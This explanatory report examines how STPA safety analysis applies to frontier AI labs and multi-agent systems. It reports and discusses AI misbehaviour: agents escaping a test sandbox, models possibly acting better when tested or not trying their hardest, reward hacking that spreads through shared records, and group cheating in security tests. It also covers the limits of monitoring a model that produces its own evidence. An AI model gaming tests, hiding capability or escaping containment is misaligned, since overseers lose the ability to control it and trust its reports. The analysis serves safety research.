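Outsiders can't easily apply STPA to a frontier AI company at present. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four safety organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that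 it expects to deepen the arrangement. An assessor who examines one safeguard could still do a useful STPA of it. Finding a duty that nobody holds is harder, because the assessor would have to speak to everyone who might hold it.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers do the analysis themselves and that regulators ask for regular figures on how well the controls work. Examples are the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of AI-written code compared with what reviewers can handle, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, the public would see only summaries and an appointed auditor would get the details.

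Google builds frontier models and its engineers use STPA on its online services, but the examples they have published concern outages. OpenAI has taken up a different tool from safety engineering, the safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that before continuing a training run, developers write a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI describes matching the rigour of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants as an aspiration. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal use of its models and draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation.

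A safety case has to show that the company has dealt with each serious hazard, and STPA is a way to find those hazards. For a training run, an analyst might write the unsafe control action "the reviewer does not stop the run after an alert because the automatic stop has not acted". The safety case would need evidence that this can't happen, such as a rule that an alert of a certain severity always stops the run, and records of drills in which such alerts stopped the run.

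### Models that may act strategically

The hardest objection to using STPA on frontier AI is that STPA's record comes from systems, such as proton gantries, that don't try to defeat their controls. A capable AI model might behave better during tests than at other times if it has goals its developers didn't intend and can tell when they are testing it. CIOL reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents worked against a limit that people had set for them, though this doesn't show that they had hidden long-term goals.

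The objection matters because STPA relies heavily on feedback. When analysts find that a controller has a wrong process model, they usually recommend another sensor or a clearer display. That works if measuring the controlled process doesn't change it. If an AI model adapts to whatever its overseers check, the new feedback can become misleading too, and the analysis can go out of date even though nobody has changed the design.

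Barrett and colleagues reply that STPA was made for systems that include people, who can also deceive, and that it has been applied to organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of employees who together know far more than any one person. They concede that an AI might differ from people in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive. Employees also have their own interests and can report one another, and a company can't count on copies of the same model to report each other.

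William Young's security version of STPA deals with intelligent attackers, and an aviation cybersecurity standard includes it. But an attacker usually starts outside the system, while a company's own model is already inside it and produces much of the feedback that staff use to judge the model.

A more practical reply is to extend STPA's worst-case assumptions about a system's surroundings to the model itself. Analysts can treat any feedback that the model could influence as wrong and check which safety constraints still hold. Control Room does fairly well, because it can cut off a job without the job's cooperation. Detection does less well, because the model produces the evidence that monitors use. OpenAI writes that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This analysis wouldn't solve the problem, but a company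 could use it to identify which of its safeguards depend on the model's honesty.

Some researchers suspect that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI, in which case no adequate control structure exists. Barrett and colleagues answer that an analysis could still be worthwhile if it showed designers that they shouldn't build the system. It could do that if the analysts found a constraint they couldn't enforce. But they might equally produce a diagram with a safeguard against every scenario they had thought of, and the company might take it as proof that the system was safe. Leveson accepts that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete. This limitation is more serious when the system may be better than the analysts at finding the hazards they missed.

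Carlucci and colleagues treat adversarial behaviour inconsistently. They set HAZOP aside partly because it doesn't suit such behaviour, but they kept FRAM, which assumes that people and machines are doing their best. They acknowledge that a model acting strategically would violate this assumption, and note that none of their FRAM findings depends on a model acting that way.

That is also true of much of their STPA. Whether a model is scheming or merely makes mistakes, a company needs to know who can pause it and how long that takes. The objection reduces how much anyone can conclude when an analysis finds no more dangers, but it doesn't discredit the dangers that STPA does find.

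Developers can also look for weaknesses by experiment. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its training environment, and they may find weaknesses that no analyst would have listed. But if the worry is that a model behaves strategically, its failure to break out is weak evidence that the environment is secure, because the model may not have tried as hard as it could.

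## AI agents, their tools and one another

AI agents use tools, share tasks with people and increasingly pass work to other agents. If most AI hazards arise from these interactions, they are largely problems of coordination between models, their operators and downstream systems, and STPA should be well suited to analysing them.

In STPA, coordination matters whenever two or more controllers act on the same process. It fails if their process models differ or if nobody has decided which controller is responsible for what. A driver and a lane-centring program have this problem if each acts as if the other is steering, and hospital staff who rely on several vendors' programs can have it too. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* lists poor coordination among the general causes of accidents.

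Two papers give some evidence of how common such failures are among AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 22% of the problems developers encountered to how the systems organise and run their agents. These included 62 faulty handoffs and 40 errors in the order of execution. One developer reported that a program meant to run several agents in turn stopped after the first.

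Coordination problems are common, but neither figure shows that they are the majority. The one-in-three figure also includes agents drifting from their task, which could happen with a single agent. The 22% covers software bugs whether or not they could hurt anyone.

### Extending the four steps

Ordinary STPA can describe a coordination problem, because the context of an unsafe control action can include what another controller is doing. But analysts go through one controller's commands at a time, and nothing reminds them to consider the other controllers. Two MIT theses that Leveson supervised add such reminders.

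Johnson (2017) introduced STPA-Coordination in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*. It adds steps to STPA for identifying how coordination could lead to an unsafe command, using four patterns of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination depends on. The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Good communication isn't enough, because two controllers can exchange every message correctly and still disagree about who decides.

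Johnson tried the method on plans to fly uncrewed aircraft in military and civil operations, and reports that it added insights to the official hazard analysis. Johnson also extended CAST in the same way and used it to re-examine a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile.

Later users also worked on military aircraft. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design*, Pennington (2024) analysed AI "wingmen" that would fly alongside human pilots, and derived 83 design considerations from 290 loss scenarios and causal factors. *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that modelling the case in software took 54 hours.

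*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to a five-day Norwegian course for people who control up to three drones. Trainees alternated between assigning the drones' tasks and handling launches, landings and batteries. Around the time they switched roles, they sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed their work. The team proposed that the display show more clearly who has authority. Because the analysis started from observers' notes and voice recordings, it is better evidence that the method can organise known problems than that it can predict new ones.

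The other thesis is from 2024. Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, introduced STPA-Teaming, for controllers that share work as a human team does. It builds on nine kinds of collaboration, such as sharing authority, handing it over, and adding or removing team members. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, had used these to classify 101 interactions in aerospace systems. The extension changes three of STPA's steps:

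- In the control structure, each controller has a model of its collaborators as well as of the process. Extra arrows show which controllers send each other messages and which merely observe each other.
- Analysts look for unsafe *combinations* of control actions as well as single ones.
- To find loss scenarios, they use the nine kinds of collaboration as prompts.

An invented example shows why combinations matter. Ana and Ben each have an AI agent that may move their shared meeting if it clashes with something else:

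| Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does not move it | Does not move it | The clash remains, perhaps because each agent is waiting for the other |
| Moves it | Does not move it | Safe, as long as Ben's agent learns the new time |
| Does not move it | Moves it | Safe, as long as Ana's agent learns the new time |
| Moves it | Moves it | Ana and Ben may go by different times |

Either agent can safely move the meeting only if the other leaves it alone. Analysts also consider the order of events. For example, Ben's agent may act on a calendar it read before Ana's agent changed it.

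The table grows quickly on larger teams. If each controller either gives or withholds each command, then:

number of combinations = 2^(controllers × control actions per controller)

Two controllers with two actions each have 16 combinations, but ten agents with three actions each have more than a billion. Kopeikin wrote an algorithm that uses abstraction to keep the number manageable and automates part of the search.

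Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly as a team, and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, another thesis that Leveson supervised, applied it to laser links between aircraft. Nobody seems to have published a trial of either extension on agents built from language models. Tetteh and colleagues used ordinary STPA to analyse an AI tool with several controllers, and Barrett and colleagues excluded systems with several AI agents from their framework.

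### A calendar agent and a private appointment

Even a single agent can cause harm through tools that all work correctly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

In their example, a user adds an appointment at noon for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent points out that a work meeting with Bob is at the same time and offers to move it to three o'clock. The user agrees, so the agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the appointment.

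The user's consent was not a safeguard, because the agent had asked about the new time but not the email. This is a coordination problem between a person and a model, since they differed on what the user had approved.

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to get from the people affected to rules that software can enforce:

1. **Values:** the user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value timely news.
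2. **Losses:** private information leaks, or people learn of a change too late.
3. **Dangerous behaviour:** for the first loss, the agent puts private information in an email.
4. **Requirements:** emails contain only essential details of the event, with no private reasons unless the user authorises them. The agent promptly tells everyone else attending about a change.
5. **Rule on data flow:** the details of an event are private to the people attending it, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient.
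6. **Rule on tool order:** after each call to the tool that changes an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

A language model might interpret the requirements loosely, so a separate program would check every tool call against the rules before it runs. Depending on the rule, the program could block an action, require it, allow it automatically or prompt the user to confirm it. Users would have fewer requests to approve, which matters because people who see too many tend to stop reading them.

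The program needs to know which data is private. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets tools supply optional hints about what they do. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output. A label of "unsure" could trigger a question to the user.

They checked the design with Alloy, a language for describing software logically. Their model covers the agent's steps, its tools and the labelled messages between them. Alloy's analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a set length for leaks of private data. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as moving a meeting and telling the participants.

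The proof covers only sequences of limited length for one narrow agent, and Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would intercept tool calls. They chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. The proof also assumes the labels are correct. If a tool labels private data as public, the check lets the data through, much as the proton gantry's alert failed when the machine's own record was wrong.

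It is also hard to tell what information an email draws on, because anything the model writes after reading the calendar may reflect what it read. The strictest policy the paper mentions would block every email after the agent has listed the events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the rule on tool order then requires it to send an email, so it can't obey both. The paper also mentions hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, which would avoid this conflict.

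The paper contains no control structure and no list of unsafe control actions, so it is only partial evidence for STPA. The missing steps might have improved the rules. An analyst who checked "send email" against STPA's four categories would ask whether an email could be sent in the wrong order, and might think of an agent that announces a new time before the calendar has accepted it. The rule on tool order doesn't prevent this, because it requires an email after every *call* to change an event, even if the call fails. Google's engineers found a similar flaw in their road closure program, which also ignored failed requests.

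### Cheating that spreads

Testing an agent alone may also fail to show how it behaves in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The study did not use STPA, but it is directly relevant to the idea that safety depends on interactions.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could usually open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

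One experiment varied the number of cheats in the record that carried the label "accepted":

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is a fairer comparison than the study's most striking one, in which 7% of agents cheated alone and 94% did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Much of that gap came from the instructions, because the agents in teams had also read a sentence saying that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents worked in teams with an empty record and without that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. Being in a team was therefore not enough to start the cheating, but seeing an accepted cheat strongly encouraged it.

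Some models copied their teammates' cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

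Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

An analyst using STPA could treat the automatic check as a controller. One unsafe control action would be accepting code tailored to a test. The analyst could easily find that but miss how far the damage spreads if the diagram shows the shared record only as a log for human staff. The agents also read the record, and many took "accepted" to mean "allowed". STPA-Teaming should help here because its diagrams include controllers that observe one another without exchanging messages.

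In these failures, the agents' process models converged on the same mistaken belief about what was allowed, so better agreement between agents would not have helped. An analyst who looks only for conflicts and gaps in responsibility would miss this kind of hazard.

Cutting the agents off from one another would also make it harder for them to police each other. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical problems. A cheat spread through their shared library and messages, but other agents used the same channels to expose it and organise resistance.

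Every task in Vaid's study was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. Groups of agents have also cheated together outside such experiments. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents did so in OpenAI's security tests. It is harder to tell how much these agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

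### Diagrams that go out of date

A control structure for a radiation machine stays accurate until someone changes the machine, but AI agents may rearrange themselves during a single task. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) distinguish five levels of agency, from systems that follow fixed rules to ones that create their own control arrangements and goals as they run.

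STPA can still be used at the lower levels, because the arrows show only possible commands. An analyst can therefore draw every tool an agent is allowed to use without predicting which it will choose. Doshi and colleagues propose checking each call at the tool, which also works whatever route the agent took to reach it. But the analyst needs a complete list of tools, which isn't possible if agents can discover new ones on an open market. Doshi and colleagues suggest restricting companies' agents to trusted vendors or certified labels.

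Teams of agents are harder to draw. In 2025, OpenAI still presented them as fixed hierarchies, but newer agents create their own structures for each task, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. To keep the diagram readable, an analyst could draw a role, such as "worker", instead of every agent. Carlucci and colleagues likewise simplified their model of an AI company because a full one would have been too dense.

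However, drawing all the workers as a single box would hide whatever passes between them. Vaid's 256 agents would become one controller, and the analysis would miss the spread of cheating among them. Two worker boxes connected by a shared record would be enough to show it.

Designers can also make the system easier to draw by having agents pass work to each other in a fixed format. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this because free text can go wrong in almost unlimited ways. With a fixed format, the analyst knows what each agent can receive from another. This would not have stopped the cheating, since the code and labels in Vaid's record already had a regular form.

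If the agents belong to different organisations, nobody may be able to draw the whole control structure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how safety engineers can reconstruct the control structure around a public body's algorithm from interviews and technical documents. This works if the people involved will talk to them. Two companies whose agents interact online may have no agreement to share such information. Neither can impose a safety constraint on the other's agent, though each can restrict what its own agent accepts and does.

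A more detailed diagram doesn't solve this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an analysis is valid only within its own boundary, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people mistake passing it for being safe. With agents, that boundary can move. A company could log which tools and agents actually exchange data, compare the log with its diagram, and suspend any unanalysed connection until the analysts have examined it.
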